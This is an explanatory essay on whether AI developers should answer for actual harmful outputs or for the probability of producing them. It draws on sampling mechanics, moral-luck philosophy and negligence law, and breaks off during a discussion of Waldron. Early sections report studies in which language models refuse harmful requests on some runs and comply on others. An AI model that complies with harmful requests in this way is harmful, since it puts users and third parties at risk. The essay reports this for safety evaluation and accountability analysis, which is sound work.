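# Should AI developers answer for harmful outputs or for the probability of producing them?

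## What is the difference between answering for an output and answering for a distribution?

Accountability for AI outputs concerns who must answer, and for what, when an AI system gives a reply that hurts someone. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model assigns probabilities to a range of possible replies to a request, and the software that runs it picks one more or less at random. A developer can therefore make harmful replies very rare without making them impossible. Whether a harmful reply occurs, and which user receives it, depends partly on chance.

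A developer could answer for the realized output, meaning the particular reply that the model gave to a particular user. Or it could answer for the probability of harmful replies, which it created by releasing the system, whether or not harm followed. The choice usually makes little difference, because riskier systems hurt more people. It matters when harm is so rare that two equally careful developers can release equally risky systems and only one of the systems injures a user.

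### How a model draws a reply

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To write a reply, the model takes the prompt (the user's request and any accompanying text) and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The software draws a token from those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The output distribution for a prompt is the set of all possible replies, each with its probability.

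Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, as the programming site Real Python explains. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, the token's probability is

P(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

In an invented case, a model's reply to a dangerous request can start with one of only two tokens. One opens a refusal. The other opens an answer, and its score is 7 points lower. At temperature 1, the model starts to answer about once in 1,100 draws. At 0.5 it does so about once in 1.2 million draws, and at 2 about once in 34. The formula is undefined at zero, so engineers define temperature zero as always taking the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, describes other common settings that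 discard the least likely tokens before the draw.

An early token can change everything after it, because the model computes each later token from the text so far. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they sample many more tokens that could change the reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested whether this sampling affects refusals by generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies from each chain. In all four models in the study, replies that shared a chain varied substantially less in whether they complied than replies that shared only the prompt. So the chain of thought a model happens to sample helps determine whether it refuses.

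A model can refuse a harmful request on one run and comply with it on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and had another model label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Over five runs at temperature 1 that differed only in their random seed, between 13% and 24% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took a single greedy reply, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them over 10,000 draws. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of their five models, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

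The rates come from small models given openly hostile requests, so they are a poor guide to how a frontier model handles ordinary traffic. But even for a frontier model, one refusal is weak evidence that it will always refuse, because the same model can refuse one person and give instructions to another who typed the same words.

### Which prompts arrive, and which reply the model draws

Chance also enters before the model has computed anything, because a developer does not know which requests will come in. The prompt distribution is the mix of requests that a model receives in use, with their frequencies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set up the problem in this way: deployment supplies a sample of queries, and the model then produces an output for each. They call the chance that a fixed query produces a given behaviour its elicitation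 probability. Averaging that chance over all the prompts gives the failure probability *p*, the chance that one reply is harmful:

*p* = Σₓ D(*x*) · *p*(*x*),

where D(*x*) is the share of requests that consist of prompt *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the chance that a reply to *x* is harmful. The prompts can matter at least as much as the draw. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, can shift *p*(*x*) by several orders of magnitude. A user's choice of phrase is outside the developer's control.

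Setting the temperature to zero removes only part of the chance in the draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large Qwen model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The replies differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores and occasionally a different top-scoring token.

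The engineers then rewrote the routines so that the order of addition stayed fixed, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A developer that accepts the slowdown can remove the randomness in sampling, but a customer often cannot even lower the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature to anything but its default. A user's post in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* reproduces a similar error from OpenAI's service.

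Even when a system is perfectly repeatable, chance still affects which prompts it receives. Every prompt in such a system has a *p*(*x*) of either 0 or 1, and the failure probability is the share of traffic made up of prompts that produce a failure. Two developers could run the same system, and one could still be unlucky because one of its customers happened to type such a prompt and none of the other developer's customers did.

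### Developers A and B

The other quantity that matters is exposure, *n*, the number of replies a system gives in a stated period. The expected number of harmful replies is *np*. The chance of at least one takes another step. A single reply is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. If replies fail independently of each other, all *n* are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is

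1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one harmful reply using a separate probability for each query, 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*). This formula assumes that replies are independent, which is an idealization. If a trick for getting past refusals spreads among users, harmful replies will come in clusters. The expected number is still *np*, but the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives because the same expected number is concentrated in fewer occasions.

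The expected number of harmful outputs is close to the chance of at least one only when the expected number, *np*, is well below 1. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and treat both quantities as roughly 1. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some days have more than one harmful output and more than a third have none.

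Suppose developers A and B ship identical systems, after identical testing and with the same information about the risks. Their users send the same mix of prompts. For each developer, *p* is 1 in 10 million and *n* is 2 million replies. Each expects 0.2 harmful replies and has an 18% chance of at least one. There is a 67% chance that neither system produces a harmful reply, a 3% chance that both do, and a 30% chance that exactly one does.

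Say that the 30% case comes about, and that A is the unlucky one. A customer asks A's system about a medicine, the reply gives a dangerous dose, and the customer takes it. B's customers come to no harm. Expected harm is failure probability times exposure times the loss per harmful reply, so if such a loss comes to $1 million, each developer created an expected harm of $200,000. The realized harm is $1 million for A and nothing for B. (A real developer would not know *p* with anything like this precision; how to estimate it is a problem of its own.)

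### Four things that answering can mean

Keshet argues that drawing a token at random is not authorship, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the system. The question is therefore for A and B, not their models. But "answer for" can mean several things, and a person might reasonably treat A and B alike in one respect and differently in another.

Blame is the judgment that someone acted wrongly. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on civilian harm from military AI, adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, on which a person is blameworthy for a harm if their action was faulty and was a significant cause of it. The fault may be recklessness (foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it) or negligence (failing to consider a probable harm). On this account, nobody can blame B for an injury, because B caused none. But if A and B had skipped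 the same safety test, one could still ask whether A had behaved any worse than B. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

Compensation moves money to the person who suffered the loss. Only A has an injured customer, but A and B might each pay their expected harm of $200,000 into a fund that covers whoever gets hurt. Punishment, such as a fine, is chiefly meant to deter and to express condemnation. A regulator could fine A for the injury, fine both developers for running the same risk, or fine neither if both had been careful enough. Decisions about compensation and punishment are partly independent, so A might owe the customer the full $1 million without having done anything that merits a fine.

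A regulator or a developer's own safety team must also decide whether a system may be released. At that point the system has given no replies to the public that they could judge, so they must rely on estimates of risk. Outputs can matter later, when the regulator has to decide whether to withdraw A's system after the accident and leave B's identical system on the market.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a practical reason to distinguish legal from moral responsibility. It holds that developers are at least partly responsible for what their AI agents do, and that some strategies would shield a developer from legal liability but still be morally risky. Settling a developer's legal liability therefore may not settle whether it did wrong.

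### The case for each position

The case for holding developers answerable for actual outputs starts with the injured customer, who took a wrong dose because of a reply the system gave. A chose to release the system to the public and stood to gain from doing so. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend "strict moral answerability" for the person who sets an AI agent's instructions and limits in advance. They argue that this person must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The same reasoning extends naturally to A, who could have tested the system for longer or released it to fewer people. On this reasoning, A has a duty to account to the customer, but because the duty holds without fault, having it does not mean that A is to blame.

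*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that people can be relieved of accountability by a mathematical guarantee that allows a small amount of bad behaviour, or by a description of the system as non-deterministic. If "one in 10 million" were a complete defence, A's customer would have no recourse, and neither would any later victim of a system that met its target. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) argues more generally that bad luck does not excuse risk-takers who could reasonably have foreseen it.

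Those who would hold developers responsible for the distribution reply that A and B made all the same decisions, including the choice of *p* and *n*, and had no say in which outputs were drawn. If A must answer for more than B, the difference depends on what customers typed and on a random number. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024), a paper on the military use of civilian AI, ties responsibility to the outcomes a developer could reasonably have foreseen, and allows that steps to make a bad outcome less likely may absolve the developer. A and B foresaw the same risk and took the same steps against it.

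This position makes B answer too, so it is not the lenient one. A third developer with the same exposure and a failure probability ten times as high would expect to cause two harmful replies, but would have a 14% chance of causing none. If it caused none and only realized outputs counted, it would have nothing to answer for. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* also includes the similar idea that a certain kind of reckless driving is morally as bad as manslaughter, although the paper favors making risk-takers bear the consequences.

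Both sides can agree that A could foresee the harm, since an 18% chance of hurting someone is not remote. They disagree about what A became responsible for by releasing the system. On one view, A accepted responsibility for whatever the system went on to do. On the other, nothing that happened after release could make A's decision, or B's, better or worse.

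## Is a developer more to blame because its model happened to cause harm?

In the 1970s the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each wrote a paper called "Moral Luck" about people whose moral standing seems to depend on events they could not control. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nagel (1979) compared a driver like this with one who had neglected to have his brakes checked. The faultless driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. The careless driver will blame himself for the death if his neglect contributed to it. If no child had run into the road, he would have blamed himself only slightly, although his neglect would have been the same.

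Developers A and B released identical systems, but only A's recommended a dangerous dose to a customer. If both took every reasonable precaution, A is like the faultless driver, and there is no reason to blame either developer. The puzzle about luck and blame arises only when the unlucky party did something wrong. So suppose A and B both skipped a test of medical questions that any careful developer would have run. They were equally negligent, but only A's negligence hurt someone.

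### The Control Principle

Nagel traces the reason for treating such pairs alike to Kant. Under the Control Principle, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. A corollary is that two people should not receive different moral assessments if they otherwise differ only because of factors beyond their control. A and B differ only in what one customer typed and which tokens the software drew. Neither developer controlled those things, so by the corollary they are equally to blame.

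People and legal systems still often treat such pairs differently. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, imagines two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who lose control of their cars on icy roads in Massachusetts. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Equal sentences also seem wrong, because a $250 fine is too little for a death and years in prison are too much for a damaged tree.

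Nagel speaks of moral luck wherever we go on judging someone for something that depended to a significant extent on factors beyond their control. He distinguishes four kinds:

- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. This is the luck that separates A from B.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. Nagel's example is a concentration camp officer who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. A developer whose rival is about to launch faces a temptation to skip tests that a developer without rivals never meets.
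- Constitutive luck is luck in one's inclinations, capacities and temperament.
- Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determined what one does, which Nagel connects with the problem of free will.

### Responsible for more, but no more to blame

Michael Zimmerman keeps the Control Principle by separating the scope of responsibility (what a person is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy the person is). On his view, A is responsible for more than B, because A is also responsible for an injury, but they are equally blameworthy. This explains why it sounds false to call A and B "equally responsible" even though A is not the worse developer.

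The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Matt Talbert's argument for separating how blameworthy an agent is from what the agent is responsible for, even though being responsible for something terrible can seem to make the agent worse. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one version, either shot alone would have killed the victim, and in the other, it took both. Theories of causation disagree about the version in which each assassin contributed more to the death, but we don't seem to need to settle that disagreement to know how blameworthy the assassins are. Talbert infers that causal contribution is irrelevant to degree of blame. If an outcome matters to blame only through the agent's causal connection to it, then the outcome is irrelevant too.

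The injury to A's customer also has several causes, including A's training choices, the wording of the request, the random draw and the customer's decision to take the dose. It would be odd if we had to work out A's share before we could tell how badly A had behaved. But the assassin case shows at most that the *size* of a causal contribution does not matter. Someone could accept this and still think it matters whether an agent contributed at all, which is where A and B differ.

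I think David Enoch's comparison with rational choice is stronger. When a basketball coach decides who takes the last shot in a tied game, we can judge the decision by the probabilities the coach had to work with, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch argues that moral assessment can work in the same way, and that we have reason to want it to, because the quality of someone's decision predicts their future conduct better than the result does. Releasing a model is this type of decision. A customer choosing between A and B next year would learn nothing from the accident about which is the safer supplier, because their systems and testing were identical.

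Zimmerman goes much further than the comparison of A and B requires. He applies the same reasoning to circumstances: a person who would freely have done wrong in another situation is as blameworthy as someone who actually did it, even if there is nothing they are responsible for. Suppose a third company would also have skipped the medical test, but ran out of money before it had a model to release. On Zimmerman's view, it is as blameworthy as A. Critics reply that many claims about what someone would have done are neither true nor false, and that nobody can be responsible without being responsible for something. Neither objection applies to B, because it skipped a real test and released a real system, and it can be blamed for that.

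### The case that results count

Nagel thinks that judging a decision only by what the agent could have known at the time leaves something out. Someone who remembers that they left a baby in a running bath will realize, as they run back upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. Because they can reach both verdicts before they know which applies, the harsher one is not just a reaction to shock. A's managers could have made the same two judgments about their model on the day they released it.

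Michael Moore argues that results affect blame. We resent people who cause harm more than people who merely risk it, and we feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. This leaves open how much a given result adds. Nagel observes that overall culpability seems to correspond to fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This formula correctly assigns no blame to the faultless driver, whose fault is zero. Taken literally, though, it would also clear B of all blame because B caused no harm, and hardly anyone thinks that skipping a safety test is innocent whenever nobody gets hurt. A workable formula would need a separate term for carelessness and would have to specify how far an injury can raise the total.

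Moore and others also argue that the Control Principle would rule out too much blame. Nobody fully controls their circumstances, their character or the events that shaped them. If lack of control cancels blame for results, it should also cancel blame for everything else that depends on these factors. Nagel writes that the area of genuine agency then seems to shrink "to an extensionless point". Anyone who wants to keep blaming people must accept some moral luck, and ruling out luck in results then looks arbitrary.

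Robert Hartman compares three would-be murderers. One sneezes and cannot pull the trigger, one fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and one kills the target. Hartman thinks the sneezer is less blameworthy than the one whose bullet was intercepted, although only circumstances separated them. He argues by analogy that the one whose bullet was intercepted is less blameworthy than the one who killed.

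Opponents have two replies. Eduardo Rivera-López argues that we should accept moral luck only where we could not hold people responsible without it. We could not judge anyone if we had to discount their circumstances, but we can easily judge people without counting results. Others deny Hartman's starting point and hold that the sneezer is just as blameworthy as the person who missed, which, if true, would leave the analogy without a basis.

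Nagel does not think the argument refutes the Control Principle. He says that if the principle were only a generalization from a few cases, we could drop it when it led to absurd results. But each time we notice a new way in which someone lacked control, we are persuaded that the lack of control matters there too. Nagel leaves the problem unsolved. For A and B, I think the replies to Hartman are good enough to block the inference from "some luck affects blame" to "this luck affects blame". They do not prove that this luck has no effect, and much then depends on whether people's reactions are what Moore thinks they are.

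### Judging one case and comparing two

Cushman tested those reactions with short stories that varied whether an agent believed an action would cause harm, whether the agent wanted harm, and whether harm followed. In one, Jenny is welding metal while her partner holds it. The versions differ in whether she expects the heat to burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. Whether harm occurred accounted for 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 22% of the variation in blame ratings, while the agent's belief accounted for 62% and 50%.

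So outcomes mattered much more for blame than for wrongness. Kupfer's (2026) review of such research, *Mental states*, also reports that people judging wrongness give most weight to what was in the agent's mind. But Jenny is a poor model for A and B, because A and B were careless and neither wanted nor expected an injury. Nobes (2023) points out that the large majority of researchers in this area have concentrated on intention and outcome, and that negligence also matters. Cushman's participants also saw only one version of each story, so they never compared a lucky agent with an unlucky one who was otherwise identical.

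Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), ran both kinds of test on a case of negligence. Anna and Beth each leave a two-year-old beside a filled bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's is unharmed. In one study, 196 people read about one of the mothers. In another, 95 people read about both and rated each. A third study asked 89 people directly whether the two deserved the same judgment. The effect sizes below are differences between average ratings, divided by a measure of the ratings' spread.

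| Judgment | Effect of outcome when people saw one mother | Effect when they saw both | Share who rated both the same | Share who agreed, when asked directly, that both deserved the same judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% | 87% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% | 82% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% | 52% |

When people compared the two mothers, the great majority blamed them equally. This counts against Moore's argument, which assumes that we blame the unlucky agent more even after reflection. But everyone who saw both stories read about the drowning first, so some may have carried their rating of the first mother over to Beth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that even if psychology explained our intuitions, philosophers would still have to work out what is right.

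A further study of 566 people examined why outcomes affect people's judgments when they see only one case. Participants credited Anna and Beth with about the same knowledge and beliefs. But those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who didn't, and they agreed more strongly that Anna should have seen the danger. Part of the extra condemnation therefore came from a belief that Anna had run a bigger risk (a form of hindsight bias), though Kneer and Machery allow that outcomes may also have had some direct effect.

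They then repeated the work with a case closer to product safety. A toymaker switches to a paint supplier with a history of lead contamination and does not test the paint. In the unlucky version the paint contains lead and three children die, while in the lucky version it contains none. Kneer and Machery report that their findings held up. The toymakers differ somewhat from A and B, because the lucky toymaker sold a safe product, whereas B sold exactly what A did.

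The two researchers observe that in ordinary life people seldom compare an actual event with a version that ended differently. The public will hear about A because a customer was hurt, and will have no reason to think about B. If side-by-side judgments are the more considered ones, anyone deciding how much to blame A should ask how much they would blame a developer that had done the same things and hurt nobody.

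### Fining only the unlucky developer

Punishment is the exception in these results. Only about half of the people in the direct comparison thought Anna and Beth deserved equal punishment, although 87% thought them equally blameworthy. If the unlucky party is no more to blame, a penalty that depends on luck needs some other justification. The philosopher David Lewis constructed one in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989) but doubted that it was good enough.

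Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Only Dee hits, and the law punishes Dee far more than Dum. Lewis finds no reason to think Dee deserves more punishment, since both were equally wicked and dangerous. Deterrence does not explain the difference either, because people who attempt murder don't separately choose whether to succeed.

Lewis then imagines an open lottery. Anyone guilty of trying to kill faces the same risk of death that they imposed on the victim. If the victim had an 80% chance of dying, the criminal draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution. Lewis changes this scheme one step at a time:

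1. An official draws the straws before the trial.
2. The official announces the result at once, so everyone knows what will happen if the court convicts.
3. Winners get a short prison sentence, so that the trial still matters when the defendant has already won.
4. A re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment.

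The last step is the existing practice, in which a murderer is executed and a failed murderer gets a short prison sentence. Lewis claims that no step makes a significant difference to justice, so if the open lottery would be just, punishing by results is just too.

Fines for harmful replies could work this way. Suppose the law fines a negligent developer $5 million for each harmful reply. A and B each expected 0.2 harmful replies, so each faced an expected fine of $1 million. A pays $5 million and B pays nothing. A developer with the same exposure and ten times the failure probability would face an expected fine of $10 million. The expected fine rises with the risk, without a court having to measure it. Lewis counts this as a great practical advantage of using the crime itself as the lottery that decides the punishment.

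Lewis's lottery applies only to people who knowingly and wrongfully put others at risk, so it gives no reason to fine A if A was careful, and it fits awkwardly if A never thought about the danger. It also requires a verdict on B, because in Lewis's scheme the court convicts both parties before one of them wins the lottery and gets the lighter punishment. If nobody investigates a developer until a customer gets hurt, B never faces a verdict. The scheme closest to Lewis's would fine both developers for skipping the test and add a large fine for the one whose system caused an injury.

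The case for a lottery is also weaker when the penalty is money. Lewis defends the fairness of lotteries partly by pointing out that we use them to share burdens that we cannot divide, or can divide only with significant losses. Unlike an execution, a fine can be divided, so a regulator that knew the failure probability could charge A and B $1 million each. A lottery is still appealing only where it is harder to measure the risk than to wait for the harm.

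Students raised two other objections in *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes. One student thought Lewis had shown at most that a lottery is acceptable, without giving any reason to want one. The match between risk and penalty gives a modest reason. Another asked why the person who missed should not get the heavier penalty, since both would still hold equal tickets. Lewis would answer that this reversed lottery matches the risk of the heavier penalty to the risk of harm only when the odds are even. Applied to developers, it would give A and B an 82% chance of the heavy fine and the developer with ten times their failure probability a 14% chance.

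Lewis himself suspected that the practice is unjust but could not say why. Enoch holds that people who reject moral luck must see a reason against any legal rule that makes someone's legal position depend on luck, though other reasons may outweigh it. Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, objects that some differences in legal status hardly affect anyone's interests. A $5 million fine plainly does affect the interests of whoever has to pay it. On Lewis's account, losing the lottery is no more evidence of guilt than drawing a short straw would be, so even if the lottery is just, it does not make A more blameworthy.

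### What the unlucky developer owes

A might have reason to respond differently from B without being worse than B. Williams's lorry driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, the thought about one's own action that it would have been much better to have acted otherwise. Only the driver can regret the child's death as something he did, though a bystander can regret it too. The driver may also express agent-regret through action, for instance by being willing to compensate the family. Williams thought we would have some doubt about a driver who got over it too easily, even if he was not at fault.

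Susan Wolf takes this further, describing a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences, including those for which one is not strictly to blame. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice demands. A, unlike B, has an injured customer, and would show this virtue by going to them, explaining what happened and offering to pay without waiting for a court to find fault.

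Moore objects that once we agree that A should blame itself more, we have no good reason to deny that A is more to blame. This objection works against anyone who asks A to blame itself more, but it has less force against someone who asks only that A look after the person it hurt. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window may owe an apology and a new pane without having done anything blameworthy. Darren Domsky's objection is harder to answer. Domsky argues that we judge the person who caused harm more harshly ourselves, as well as wanting that person to feel worse. The side-by-side experiments partly answer this. Of the people who rated both mothers, 87% blamed them equally, although Anna's average rating was still somewhat harsher than Beth's.

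Henning Jensen gives a practical reason for treating the two differently while holding them equally culpable. Everyone takes some careless risks, and if we blamed people for each one as severely as for causing a death, we would demand so much care that they could no longer function as moral agents. This argument makes sense for drivers and parents but is less convincing for companies that employ people to test their products, so I doubt it protects B much.

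Agent-regret applies imperfectly to companies, because it is doubtful that a company feels anything. Its employees can, and the company can act on what they feel. Williams suggested asking whether the agent would stop feeling uneasy if they learned that insurance had already paid the victim. If so, the agent sees the harm as a loss that somebody had to cover, not as something closely connected to what they did. A developer that insures itself against harmful replies and gives them no further thought has this attitude to its customers' injuries. An injured customer would get the money either way, but might reasonably also want an explanation and a repaired system.

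### A company that knew the risk

Unlike the careless driver, who forgot about his brakes, a developer may have estimated the risk and approved the release knowing there was an 18% chance of at least one harmful reply. That knowledge would matter on Michael Otsuka's view of moral luck. He borrows a distinction between brute luck, which befalls people, and option luck, which comes from a risk they should have anticipated and could have declined. He thinks that a reckless driver who kills a dog can be more blameworthy than an equally reckless driver who hits nothing, but that a careful driver who kills a dog has only had bad brute luck and is not blameworthy.

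A's accident looks like bad option luck, since A foresaw the risk and could have declined to release. But a careful driver also knows that driving sometimes kills. Otsuka's two drivers differ in whether the risk they took was acceptable, and the same test must apply to a developer that has estimated its model's risk. If the risk was acceptable, estimating it in advance was part of being careful. If it was too high, releasing the model knowingly was worse than doing so through an oversight, but this is equally true of B. Zimmerman's distinction also applies here, since A's gamble gave it more to answer for, but B took the same gamble.

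It might also matter where the chance comes from. The developer built the random draw into its language model, whereas a gunman has nothing to do with the gust of wind that deflects his bullet. Moore argues that we ordinarily call a result lucky only when it is freakish, well away from what normally happens, and that a murderer who hits the target controlled the killing in the ordinary sense even though he didn't control the wind. By this standard it is hard to say whether A was unlucky, because a failure with odds of one in 10 million looks freakish for a single reply, but an 18% chance of at least one failure over two million replies does not.

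Herstein points out that control comes in degrees and includes the ability to raise or lower the probability of an event. A had a good deal of this control, since it could have run the test, filtered replies about medicines or released the system to fewer people. It therefore cannot say that the injury was entirely beyond its control. But B had exactly the same control, so this is a reason to hold both developers to a high standard, not to blame A more.

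Software also makes the comparison unusually clean, because two copies of a model with the same settings have the same output distribution. No hidden difference in the product could make A's version more dangerous. With Dee and Dum, we have to suppose that they tried equally hard, and in a real case we might suspect that the one who hit had aimed more carefully. Companies also have more control over their character than people, who don't choose their temperament. A company can rewrite its release procedures and replace the managers who ignored them, so it has a weaker claim than a person that its habits are a matter of luck.

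Some luck comes earlier, as with the toymakers' paint. Training a model involves random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order of its data, so two developers could follow the same recipe and end up with different failure probabilities. But each can test its model before release, even though no test can predict which customer will receive the harmful reply. A developer that does not test is at fault for that omission, whether its model turns out to be the safer or the more dangerous one.

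## Why does negligence law judge conduct by risk but award damages only for harm?

If A's customer sues over the dangerous dose, the usual claim in the United States and England is negligence, which is part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The customer must show that A failed to take the care a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable risk. This depends on what A did before release, and the answer is the same for B. But the customer must also show an injury, and nobody can show that B's system injured them. A alone would therefore owe damages, even if both developers were careless in skipping the medical test.

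### Breach looks forward, damage looks back

In most American states, a negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, that the defendant breached it through careless conduct, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the careless conduct caused that harm (Adar and Perry, *Negligence Without Harm*, 2022).

Duty concerns the people A had to be careful towards. A could foresee that someone who asks about a medicine may take the dose its system recommends. Breach concerns A's conduct, which a court judges ex ante, by what A knew or should have known before the event. At that point nobody had typed anything, so the court has to consider the whole range of requests the system might receive and replies it might give. Causation and damage concern what happened next. The court decides them ex post, and the only reply that matters is the one the customer read. (A separate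 body of law covers defective products and does not always require carelessness.)

American judges have said bluntly that a negligence claim requires harm. In a case about Firestone tires, one appeals court wrote, "No injury, no tort." Five years earlier, it had written that speeding is "wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". When a smoker sued Philip Morris because cigarettes had raised her risk of lung cancer, the Oregon Supreme Court held in 2008 that the threat of future harm was not enough to support her claim.

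Adar and Perry's main example is Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose employer, a railroad, negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He had no symptoms, but he sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. If he had developed cancer, he would have been entitled to compensation. Adar and Perry add that negligence law would not even have let him get a court order to stop the exposure while it was happening.

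B's customers have a weaker case than Buckley because most of them never asked about medicines. Harm matters in other torts too. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia court considered both whether OpenAI had taken care and whether a false reply had damaged the man it described.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. The crew of a tug, the *Carroll*, adjusted the ropes that held a row of barges to a pier, and soon afterwards six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. When the barge's owner sought compensation, the court had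 to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

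To apply the formula to an AI system, we compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss that it would prevent. If the precaution lowers the failure probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ over *n* replies, and each harmful reply costs *L*, a careful developer adopts it when

*B* < *n* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and halves a failure probability of 1 in a million, and each harmful reply does $10,000 of damage. For a developer that gives a billion replies a year, the filter cuts the expected number of harmful replies from 1,000 to 500. This prevents $5 million of loss, so the developer is negligent if it leaves the filter out. For a developer that gives 100 million replies a year, the filter cuts the expected number from 100 to 50 and prevents only $500,000 of loss, so leaving it out is not negligent. The filter's cost equals the loss it prevents at 400 million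 replies a year.

So two customers could receive identical harmful replies, and only the larger developer's customer would have a claim. Hand similarly observed that a loose barge is more dangerous in a crowded harbor or when a storm threatens.

Exposure makes this difference only because the filter has a fixed price, while the expected loss it prevents, half a cent per reply, grows with traffic. If the filter's cost also grew with traffic, as it would if a second model had to read every reply, only the cost per reply would matter, and a filter that cost a fifth of a cent per reply would be worth installing at any scale. Small developers can also share fixed costs. If ten companies with 100 million replies each bought the filter together, each would pay $200,000 to prevent $500,000 of expected loss, and a court could reasonably expect them to do so.

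The formula permits the small developer to save $2 million even though 50 more people will be injured. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, explains why someone might object to this. A person can rationally run a risk whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, since both fall on that person. It may still be unreasonable to impose the risk on someone else, who suffers the harm and may not value the benefit. But Keating also accepts that nobody could do anything if they had to avoid all risk to others. Even if the small developer may release its system without the filter, somebody has to bear the cost of the 50 injuries. Negligence law leaves that cost with the victims, while strict enterprise liability, which Keating prefers, would charge it to the activity that caused the injuries.

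### Fate and Fortune

Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, objects to how negligence law assigns damages once a court has found carelessness. Two drivers, Fate and Fortune, pass through a shopping district, and each looks away from the road for a moment at a shoe sale. Fortune finishes his journey without incident and owes nothing. Fate fails to notice that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist named Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, a modest sum for such an injury but enough to bankrupt Fate.

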